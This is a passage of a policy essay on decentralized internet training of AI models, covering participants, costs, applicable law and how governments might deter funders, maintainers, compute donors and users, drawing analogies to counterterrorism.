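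|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved providers, up to 14 machines with 112 GPUs at once | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | about 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, reported March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with at least eight top-end GPUs, up to 20 participants counted at once | about 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
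| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone with a suitable GPU, about 60 machines at once | 3 × 10²² | – |

Covenant-72B was the first of these models to do well. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B (65.6 percent), which Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023, but it did worse on some other tests. Consilience, which Nous Research trained on its Psyche network, did no better than guessing in the version that Lidin and colleagues tested.

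Pluralis was trying to show that its system worked, so Avraham and colleagues judged the model mainly by its training error. The error stayed close to that of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster, but that run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

Some well-known projects were less decentralized than people might assume. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines connected over the internet, but mostly to produce practice answers for improving an existing model, which requires much less communication than training from scratch. The company then ran the larger INTELLECT-3 project centrally.

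0G Labs (2026) claims to have set an earlier record in July 2025 by training a model of 107 billion weights, using technology it developed with China Mobile. In its press release, the company calls the research peer-reviewed but cites only a preprint site, which does not referee papers. The company had just begun retraining the model publicly and promised to publish the weights afterward.

### The people who lend processors

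Compute donors are the largest group in these projects, but there are fewer of them than the publicity suggests. In the Pluralis run, 330 outside machines took part over 40 days, with about 60 connected at any time. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) described the run as using "thousands" of GPUs.

Pluralis supplied roughly half the computing power. It ran all the machines for the first and last parts of the model, which made up 30 percent of the pooled capacity, and 4 of the roughly 16 machines on each of the five middle parts. Its total share was about 48 percent if its machines on the middle parts were typical, and about 56 percent if they matched the ones it used for the first and last parts.

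Many of the outside machines were probably rented servers rather than gaming computers, since the median one had 504 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. Around the 40,000th training step, a large group of them left at once. Avraham and colleagues mention an operator withdrawing and an outage at a provider as possible causes, and either would mean that many machines depended on one party. The training error jumped, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

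Clients at 612 internet addresses tried to join the Pluralis run, and 208 got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. Machines left 607 times during the run, and others replaced them. In this role, at least, the replacement pool was much larger than the number of people needed, although half of those who gave up did so within eight minutes.

Covenant AI's participants needed much more expensive equipment. Each had to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center GPUs, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. They must also have needed fast connections, because with 20 participants, each had to download nearly 40 gigabytes in every round. Lidin and colleagues report that this took 70 seconds on lines of up to 500 megabits a second, but at that speed it would take about ten minutes. The figures fit if they meant 500 megabytes a second, or 4 gigabits, a speed few households have.

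They counted at least 70 participants over the whole run, which they call a lower bound because they counted network identities, and those can change hands. But one owner can hold several identities, so the number of independent owners could be lower. No single identity dominated, since the system used an average of 17 in each round and limited the influence of unusually large updates. About seven more trained in each round without having their work counted, and could replace anyone who left.

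### Paying and checking strangers

A stranger who lends a processor may send back junk, either to sabotage the model or to collect payment without doing the work. Covenant AI handled this with a program called Gauntlet. A validator, a computer that scores the others, applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text it had assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. An update copied from another participant would tend to help no more on the assigned text than on other text, and the validator marked down whoever sent it.

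The rewards came through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. People who buy TAO are indirectly paying the compute donors, because the payments have value only as long as somebody wants the token.

Pluralis relied more on screening machines before they joined. The company ran a single program that admitted each machine after checking its memory, its connection and whether its software was an unmodified copy of the official version. The program issued credentials that expired, so Pluralis could remove any contributor by not renewing their credentials. Contributors could see their scores and rankings on a public website.

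### The maintainers

Maintainers control the code, the releases and the rules for taking part, and they are the smallest group in these projects. Twelve people wrote the Pluralis paper, all from the company. Nine wrote the Covenant-72B paper, six of them from Covenant AI. Authorship is only a rough guide to who can change the code, but it suggests about a dozen maintainers per project.

Pluralis has published its code, so anyone can copy it and start another run. They could not alter the run in progress, because the company's program rejected modified versions. Only Pluralis machines did the averaging that kept the copies of the model consistent. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and say they want future versions to work without those nodes.

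Covenant AI depended on people outside the company. In April 2026, a few weeks after publishing its model, it left Bittensor. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more control over the network than its open public image suggested. Dare said that Covenant AI had lost its token payments and moderation rights, and that visible token sales had put it under economic pressure. Nobody had independently confirmed these claims when BTC-ECHO published. If Dare is right, one man could stop the payments that funded the processors, even though anyone could lend them.

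### Investors and token buyers

A small group of venture capital firms funds the companies. In 2025 the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm led a $50 million investment in Nous Research, and Founders Fund led a $15 million investment in Prime Intellect. Union Square Ventures and CoinFund led a $7.6 million investment in Pluralis, and CoinFund had also backed Prime Intellect.

Token buyers are a much larger and more scattered group. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* reported that TAO's price had fallen by a fifth in a day and that all TAO in circulation was worth about $2.5 billion after Covenant AI left. It also repeated a social media user's unverified claim that Covenant AI had sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10 million. Most of these buyers have no say over any particular training run, and many may not know which runs their money supports.

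### Where the models are kept and who uses them

Covenant AI released its weights under a license that lets anyone copy, change and use them. Open weights need a host, and Lidin and colleagues found INTELLECT-1, Consilience and their own model all on one website, Hugging Face. The site had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures reported in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The Covenant run also used a single storage company, Cloudflare, to pass updates between participants during training.

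Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has since asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that the deal was still pending in mid-November, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia made the GPUs for at least three of the four training runs in the table, and the purchase would also give it the main place to get the finished models.

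Pluralis wants to avoid releasing weights. In its design, each contributor holds one part of the model and nobody can extract the whole, so the contributors could keep its value for themselves. The 2026 run did not achieve this, because Pluralis had machines working on every part and stored copies of every part.

Users are the hardest group to count because a person who has downloaded a model can run it without telling anyone. The companies also sell other things. Prime Intellect, for example, rents out processors and runs models for customers. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, report that people had downloaded the company's coding assistant more than 300,000 times since August. The company rewrote the assistant using more than 2,000 copies of it, which ran on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weights model that Prime Intellect did not train.

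### The distance from the largest company models

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest company models of that year. The computing used in internet training runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest company models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

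Epoch AI doubted that decentralized projects would catch up with companies' largest training runs, because the projects would have trouble finding enough processors. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have carried out a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to GPT-4's. The equipment behind Bitcoin, worth about $30 billion, would be enough for a larger run than any company had done. Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the current pace of twentyfold a year could last three to six years. But at that pace, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years, and the gap would still be about twentyfold.

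Twentyfold growth from the largest run in Epoch AI's estimate would mean a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026. The runs of 2026 have already fallen behind that pace. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that number of operations, and Pluralis-8B, which came later, used far fewer.

Epoch AI may also have overstated Covenant AI's computing power. It estimated that the company's network had about 300 times less than a leading data center. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply that 20 participants together performed about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, nearly 4,000 times less than the same data center.

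Smaller runs can still produce useful models, since better methods and chips get more out of each operation. Epoch AI expects internet projects to trail the frontier, but not by very much, and points out that rules that rely on monitoring large data centers would not cover them.

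## What funders, maintainers, compute donors and users could lose

Many of the people behind internet training runs have a company, a career or expensive equipment to lose. Analysts thought al-Qaeda's outer members had similar things to lose. The comparison is about how the two kinds of network are structured and does not imply guilt. Most people in decentralized AI projects want to do research or run a business. The projects are lawful, so a government that wanted to deter them would first have to decide what to forbid.

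Nobody seems to have applied the counterterrorism work on roles to AI developers. *Beyond Misuse*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, describes a literature focused on three questions: how violent groups misuse AI, how that misuse may change, and how AI can help counterterrorism. The nearest work on deterrence is about states. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from racing to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). For terrorists and other rogue actors, they proposed keeping advanced chips and model weights out of their hands, which limits what they can do rather than deterring them through fear.

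*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, checks the sabotage threat against the conditions for deterrence. It sees value in a ladder of responses, from small covert attacks to large open ones, because the other side gets a chance to back down. It also argues that the gains from superintelligence are hard to define, which makes it hard to know how large a threat would have to be. Neither work divides a project into roles, so the pairings below are untested.

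### What the law forbids

Of the laws now in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to covering today's projects. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model generally counts as "general-purpose" once its training has taken about 10²³ operations. Training Covenant-72B took about five times that many, and Consilience about three times. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below that threshold.

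Anyone who offers such a model in Europe must document it, but the Act relaxes the rules for models under a free and open-source license. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, developers of these open models need not keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a European representative. They must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) adds that the license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, though the European Commission may allow some proportionate restrictions. Covenant-72B's Apache license grants all four rights.

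The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that starts at 10²⁵ operations and requires safety evaluations. A developer who breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small company with no European customers or assets might not take that risk very seriously, much as a donor in Riyadh could ignore an American asset freeze.

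The table compares the main rules and proposals with the four internet training runs described earlier.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training operations at which it applies | Runs it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | About 10²³ | Consilience and Covenant-72B |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | More than 10²⁵ | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ | None |
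| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | A new federal department would decide | Unknown |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | Proposal only | Monitoring from 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | All four monitored, none banned |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarizes several of these rules, including a California law that requires large developers to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. The largest training run over the internet so far used about one two-hundredth of the computation needed for that law to apply.

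Most federal proposals would miss these projects too. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would apply only to makers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft in September, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

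The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the proposal most likely to apply to volunteers. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that developers would need government authorization to build or distribute certain advanced models. Company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could seize assets connected with a violation. A volunteer maintainer or a person who lends processors might count as an unaffiliated individual.

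Wilkins (2026) writes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the new department could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed. That would let the law keep up with technical progress, but maintainers who kept to small models could not be sure those models would remain legal.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to introduce it again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

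The treaty proposal would affect compute donors as well as developers, because it would require registration of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Every participant in the Covenant run needed at least eight B200s, each a little more than twice as powerful as an H100, so all of them would have had to register. A person with one gaming card would not need to register. Rahman calculates that a well-funded developer could still split a large run among unregistered sites, and recommends chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and registration rules that also count memory.

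American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries, but have generally not covered published weights. They affect these projects mainly by limiting who can own the hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that such controls remain useful because the new methods reduce communication between chips but not the number of chips needed. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress were pressing for stricter controls in the year-end defense bill.

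Sanctions law may be a more immediate risk for a small project than any AI law. Anyone with the right equipment could join the Covenant run and earn tokens without the company's approval. If a participant had been on the American sanctions list, an American who helped pay him could have broken the law without knowing it, regardless of the model's size.

### Funders

Venture capital firms resemble al-Qaeda's rich donors, and token buyers resemble the many small givers who may not know where their money goes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* estimates that the best-known decentralized AI startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. This included $50 million for Nous Research and $43 million for Gensyn, which is building a network for training on other people's computers.

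An investor should be easier to deter than someone who donates out of religious duty, because the investor mainly wants a profit. Suppose a firm can pay $10 million for a stake that it expects to be worth $15 million on average. A one in three chance that the government would seize the stake would wipe out the expected gain, since two thirds of $15 million is $10 million. A smaller chance would probably be enough to deter the firm, since it could invest in another AI company without that risk.

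Seizure is unlikely under current law, and shareholders are not normally liable for what a company does. The closest parallel is the prosecutors' remark about Dragonfly during the Tornado Cash trial, which came too late to affect the firm's investment. A threat can deter funders only if it comes before the next round of funding.

Investors are also replaceable to some extent. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia is working with AI developers to expand access to open models. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models themselves, so it has a reason to fund projects that frightened investors abandon. Universities and governments also fund open models.

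Runs of today's size are cheap enough that scaring investors would not stop them quickly. The Covenant run lasted about 80 days, judging by the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report. With about 24 participants active at a time, each using eight GPUs, it took roughly 375,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, that is $1.5 million, or about 3 percent of what Nous Research had raised. A run 20 times larger, at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, would cost about $30 million at the same rate, so investors' fears would do more to prevent larger runs than to stop projects from repeating past ones.

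Token buyers are too numerous, and know too little about particular runs, to be threatened individually. But they trade on exchanges run by companies that could lose their licenses and bank accounts, and pressure on those companies could lower the token's price. Tornado Cash's token lost 60 percent of its value within days of the sanctions. A similar fall in TAO, Bittensor's token, would cut the value of what compute donors are paid by the same proportion, without anyone threatening them.

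### Maintainers

Maintainers are scarce, like bomb-makers, and they set the rules that others follow, like the leaders of a terrorist network. They could lose their liberty, their careers and their reputation among other programmers. The government of the country where they live could threaten all three, as the Dutch and American cases against the Tornado Cash developers showed. Companies that host code could threaten them with less.

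Unlike most terrorists, maintainers have good alternatives, such as well-paid jobs at large AI companies. Lack of alternatives helped keep leaders and violent operatives inside terrorist groups, so a smaller threat should be enough to make a maintainer quit, provided he believes the government will then leave him alone. But some maintainers believe strongly that no company or state should control AI, and they would remain if threats drove out the others, as Shapiro's account of committed and uncommitted members would predict.

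Some penalties could make a maintainer harder to deter later. Wilkins reports that Sanders's bill would let the government ban individual employees from the industry for ten years. The threat of a ban gives an engineer a strong reason to obey, but once banned, he no longer has the job that made him careful. He is then in a similar position to the clerics in Nielsen's study who turned to jihadist preaching after their careers failed.

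How easily others can replace a maintainer depends on whether the government wants to stop one run or all such runs. The Pluralis run needed the company's own machines, so frightening a dozen employees could have ended it. The knowledge behind such runs is much more widely available. Covenant AI's researchers have published their methods, and Google researchers, who developed the DiLoCo technique, published a version in 2026 that can handle hardware failures and mixed types of chips. If a government scared off one startup, many people could still start another run.

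The largest pool of substitutes is in China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights, partly because American companies release open models irregularly. If the United States deterred its own maintainers, users could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek, as many already have. Washington would then have the same problem with Chinese developers that it had with Saudi donors, because in both cases their own government is best able to threaten them.

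Beijing may restrict open models for its own reasons. In October 2026 China proposed export controls, open for public comment until November 15, on models that took 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion weights or ranked among the world's top ten, among other things. The draft would also cover core technologies for models trained on important Chinese data. If adopted in this form, the rules could reduce the supply of the strongest open models but leave most smaller ones available.

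### Compute donors

Someone who lends processors acts as a logistician, like the landlord or supplier who gives a terrorist cell what it needs to operate. The owner of eight Nvidia B200 chips could lose equipment worth several hundred thousand dollars, along with business customers. Someone who lends a gaming graphics card has much less to lose, perhaps a few dollars in tokens and a clean record. Governments could threaten large donors through the companies that sell chips or rent out servers, but they would have to find small donors one at a time.

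In the Covenant run, an average of 24.4 participants were active at a time, and the system used the work of 16.9 of them in each round, with a maximum of 20. Suppose half the active participants had stopped and nobody had replaced them. If all the remaining 12.2 had done usable work, the run would have slowed to 72 percent of its speed and taken 111 days instead of 80. If the system had kept accepting only the usual 69 percent of submissions, the run would have taken 160 days.

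Lidin and colleagues counted network identities, so nobody knows how many owners there were. Suppose that two companies ran six of 24 machines each and 12 other owners ran one each. The government could remove half the computing power by deterring only the two companies. If it instead deterred seven of the 14 owners at random, the run could lose between seven and 17 machines.

The system used about 135 B200s at a time (16.9 × 8). If 20 home computers running for part of the day could replace one B200, the same work would take about 2,700 home computers. No project has trained a model this large that way, but *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes breaking training into pieces that consumer machines can handle, so that networks of smaller actors could train capable models.

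| | Two companies supply half | 2,700 home computers |
|---|---|---|
| Donors to deter in order to remove half the capacity | 2 | 1,350 |
| Length of the run if nobody replaces them | 111 to 160 days | 160 days |
| Replacements needed | 12 sets of eight B200s | 1,350 home computers |

In both cases the government only delays the run, unless the delay makes the project run out of money or interest. Home donors are also easier to replace. The 1,350 replacements would be about half of 1 percent of the roughly 280,000 GPUs that Folding@home, the volunteer computing project, had at its peak. But many of those volunteers were helping to study diseases during a pandemic, and might not lend their computers to train a company's language model.

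Large compute donors should be easier to deter because they can rent out their hardware elsewhere. At $4 an hour each, eight B200s would bring in about $61,000 over 80 days. If Bittensor paid a fifth more, about $73,000, the donor would give up only $12,000 by leaving. A 3 percent chance of losing $400,000 worth of equipment would be enough to make the donor leave. One seizure among 14 owners would be a rate of about 7 percent.

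Suppose a home donor values taking part at $50 and faces a fine of $1,000. She would stop if she expected a 5 percent chance of being fined. With 2,700 donors, a government would need 135 cases to reach that rate through enforcement alone. It might need fewer, since use of Tornado Cash fell by about 72 percent without any campaign of prosecutions against ordinary users, and most people would give up a hobby if it became a crime.

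The payment system can undo part of this effect. Lidin and colleagues designed the rewards to attract new participants quickly when others left. If the network paid out a fixed total, the departure of half the donors would double the pay of the rest to about $146,000 each. Staying would then be worth $85,000 more than renting the machines out, and deterring the same owner would take a 21 percent chance of losing the equipment. At least 70 identities took part during the run. If all had been available at once, the government would have had to deter 51 to leave one of the 20 places empty.

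A large group of donors cannot easily keep a run secret. If each of 2,700 donors had a one in a thousand chance of reporting it to the authorities, there would be about a 93 percent chance that at least one did. Detecting the run is therefore much easier than finding the people who lent the computers.

Some sceptics think governments could not control small donors at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an argument by Mueller that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The argument is strong against a ban on lending gaming cards but weaker against rules for owners of data-center GPUs, because few companies make those GPUs and each sale is large enough to record.

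### Users

Users correspond to a terrorist group's sympathizers, but a published model depends on its users far less than the group depends on its sympathizers. People leaving the Tornado Cash pools made it harder for a thief to hide, but if nine tenths of Covenant-72B's users deleted it, the model would work just as well for the rest. A threat to users could still affect a project indirectly, since companies need customers and token prices depend on demand.

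Private users have little reason to fear punishment, because a person can run a downloaded model at home without anyone noticing. Businesses have more to lose because they have customers, contracts and regulators, and their employees can report them. Governments have mostly put pressure on people they already control. In February 2025, for example, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, a rule the government could enforce as an employer.

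Users who modify a model can fall under the EU's rules for developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Covenant AI turned its model into a chat assistant with further training on about 14.8 billion tokens, or 1.3 percent of the amount used to train the original. A user who did the same to another company's model would be far below the limit.

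The supply of users is hard to exhaust, and most users have done nothing a government would want to stop. Threatening all of them would, like a curfew, burden the few dangerous users no more than everyone else. Threatening to punish a particular use, such as writing malicious software, would better target the dangerous users, and criminal law often punishes such uses already.

### After the weights are published

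Once weights are public, threatening the maintainer can stop only later releases. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that developers lose control at publication, and that export controls can still work only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The finished model no longer depends on compute donors either, so arresting everyone who trained Covenant-72B would leave every downloaded copy intact.

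Covenant AI also published versions of the model from partway through training. If the company had stopped halfway under threat, another group with enough processors could have continued from the last published version. A project that releases its unfinished work therefore gives a government less time to deter anyone.

If Hugging Face took down a model, casual users would find it harder to get and determined ones would get it elsewhere, much as happened when YouTube removed al-Awlaki's lectures. But models lose value faster than sermons, because people who use AI often switch as soon as something better appears. Preventing the next release can therefore matter a good deal even when nothing can be done about the last one.

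Running a powerful model for many people takes expensive hardware, most of it in data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* treats this as a remaining point of control, because governments can ask cloud companies to refuse particular customers or uses. It warns that control would be harder if many separate computers could train and run a model together without a coordinator, which no project had fully achieved when the paper was written.

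Pluralis plans to keep weights divided among contributors. If nobody held a complete copy, the model could run only while somebody supplied each of its seven parts. Deterring every holder of any one part would disable the model, even if the holders of the other six carried on. The project could protect itself by giving each part to more people. This weakness was still theoretical in the 2026 run, because the company kept copies of every part.

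The timing of a threat also affects how maintainers respond. If a government announced that publishing certain weights would become illegal in six months, some maintainers would hurry to publish before then, just as some al-Qaeda operatives moved money during the 30 days the Security Council gave the Taliban. A shorter period would reduce the rush but leave honest developers less time to learn the rules. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether governments could implement a ban on open weights and what a ban would mean for countries that want control over their own technology.

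### Whether governments should make the threat

Open models have benefits that a threat could destroy. Researchers can examine and modify them, which they can't do with a model available only through a company's website. According to *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), the EU wrote its exemptions because it recognized the value of open source for research, innovation and economic growth. Cooperative projects might also train on private data without collecting it in one place, and could give people an alternative to depending on a few large companies.

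Competition is another reason for restraint. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition among firms hosting the same open model pushes its price down toward the cost of computing. It proposes letting American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they regularly release capable open models that have passed independent risk evaluations. This would give companies a reason to release models safely, whereas most of the proposals above only penalize unsafe releases.

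In the United States, threatening to punish people for publishing model weights also raises a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Weights are hard to classify because a person can publish them and a computer can use them to act. If courts treated them only as speech, even a narrow rule against releasing a dangerous model could be struck down.

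Unclear rules may scare people away from lawful activity. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that the EU's rules could be hard on open-source projects with many individual contributors and no company behind them. A company can hire a lawyer to find out whether it is a "provider", but a volunteer may leave. American Muslims who were afraid to give to lawful charities pulled back in a similar way. The EU did exempt people who publish free tools and components, other than general-purpose models, from some of the duties it places on companies that supply AI systems.

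The main argument for pressure is that nobody can recall published weights. If a future open model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, punishing its maintainer after the release would not remove the danger. Governments would need to deter the release, and they might have less warning if training no longer required one large data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the ability to physically detect large training runs could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to grow.

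How much deterrence matters depends on what the projects can produce that people can't already get elsewhere. Covenant-72B performed about as well as a model Meta released in 2023, so deterring its publication would have prevented almost no additional harm. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* similarly suggests that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the best ones and defenses improve in the meantime. But a model that lags behind may still become dangerous if defenses don't improve fast enough.

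Pressure would be easiest to justify against a maintainer about to release a model that had failed a specific safety test. The maintainer would know what to avoid and could escape punishment by fixing or withholding the model. A threat against everyone who donates compute would fall mostly on people who cannot tell what the finished model will do. But a threat tied to safety tests requires tests that reliably distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and someone to run them before a project with no large company behind it releases its model.
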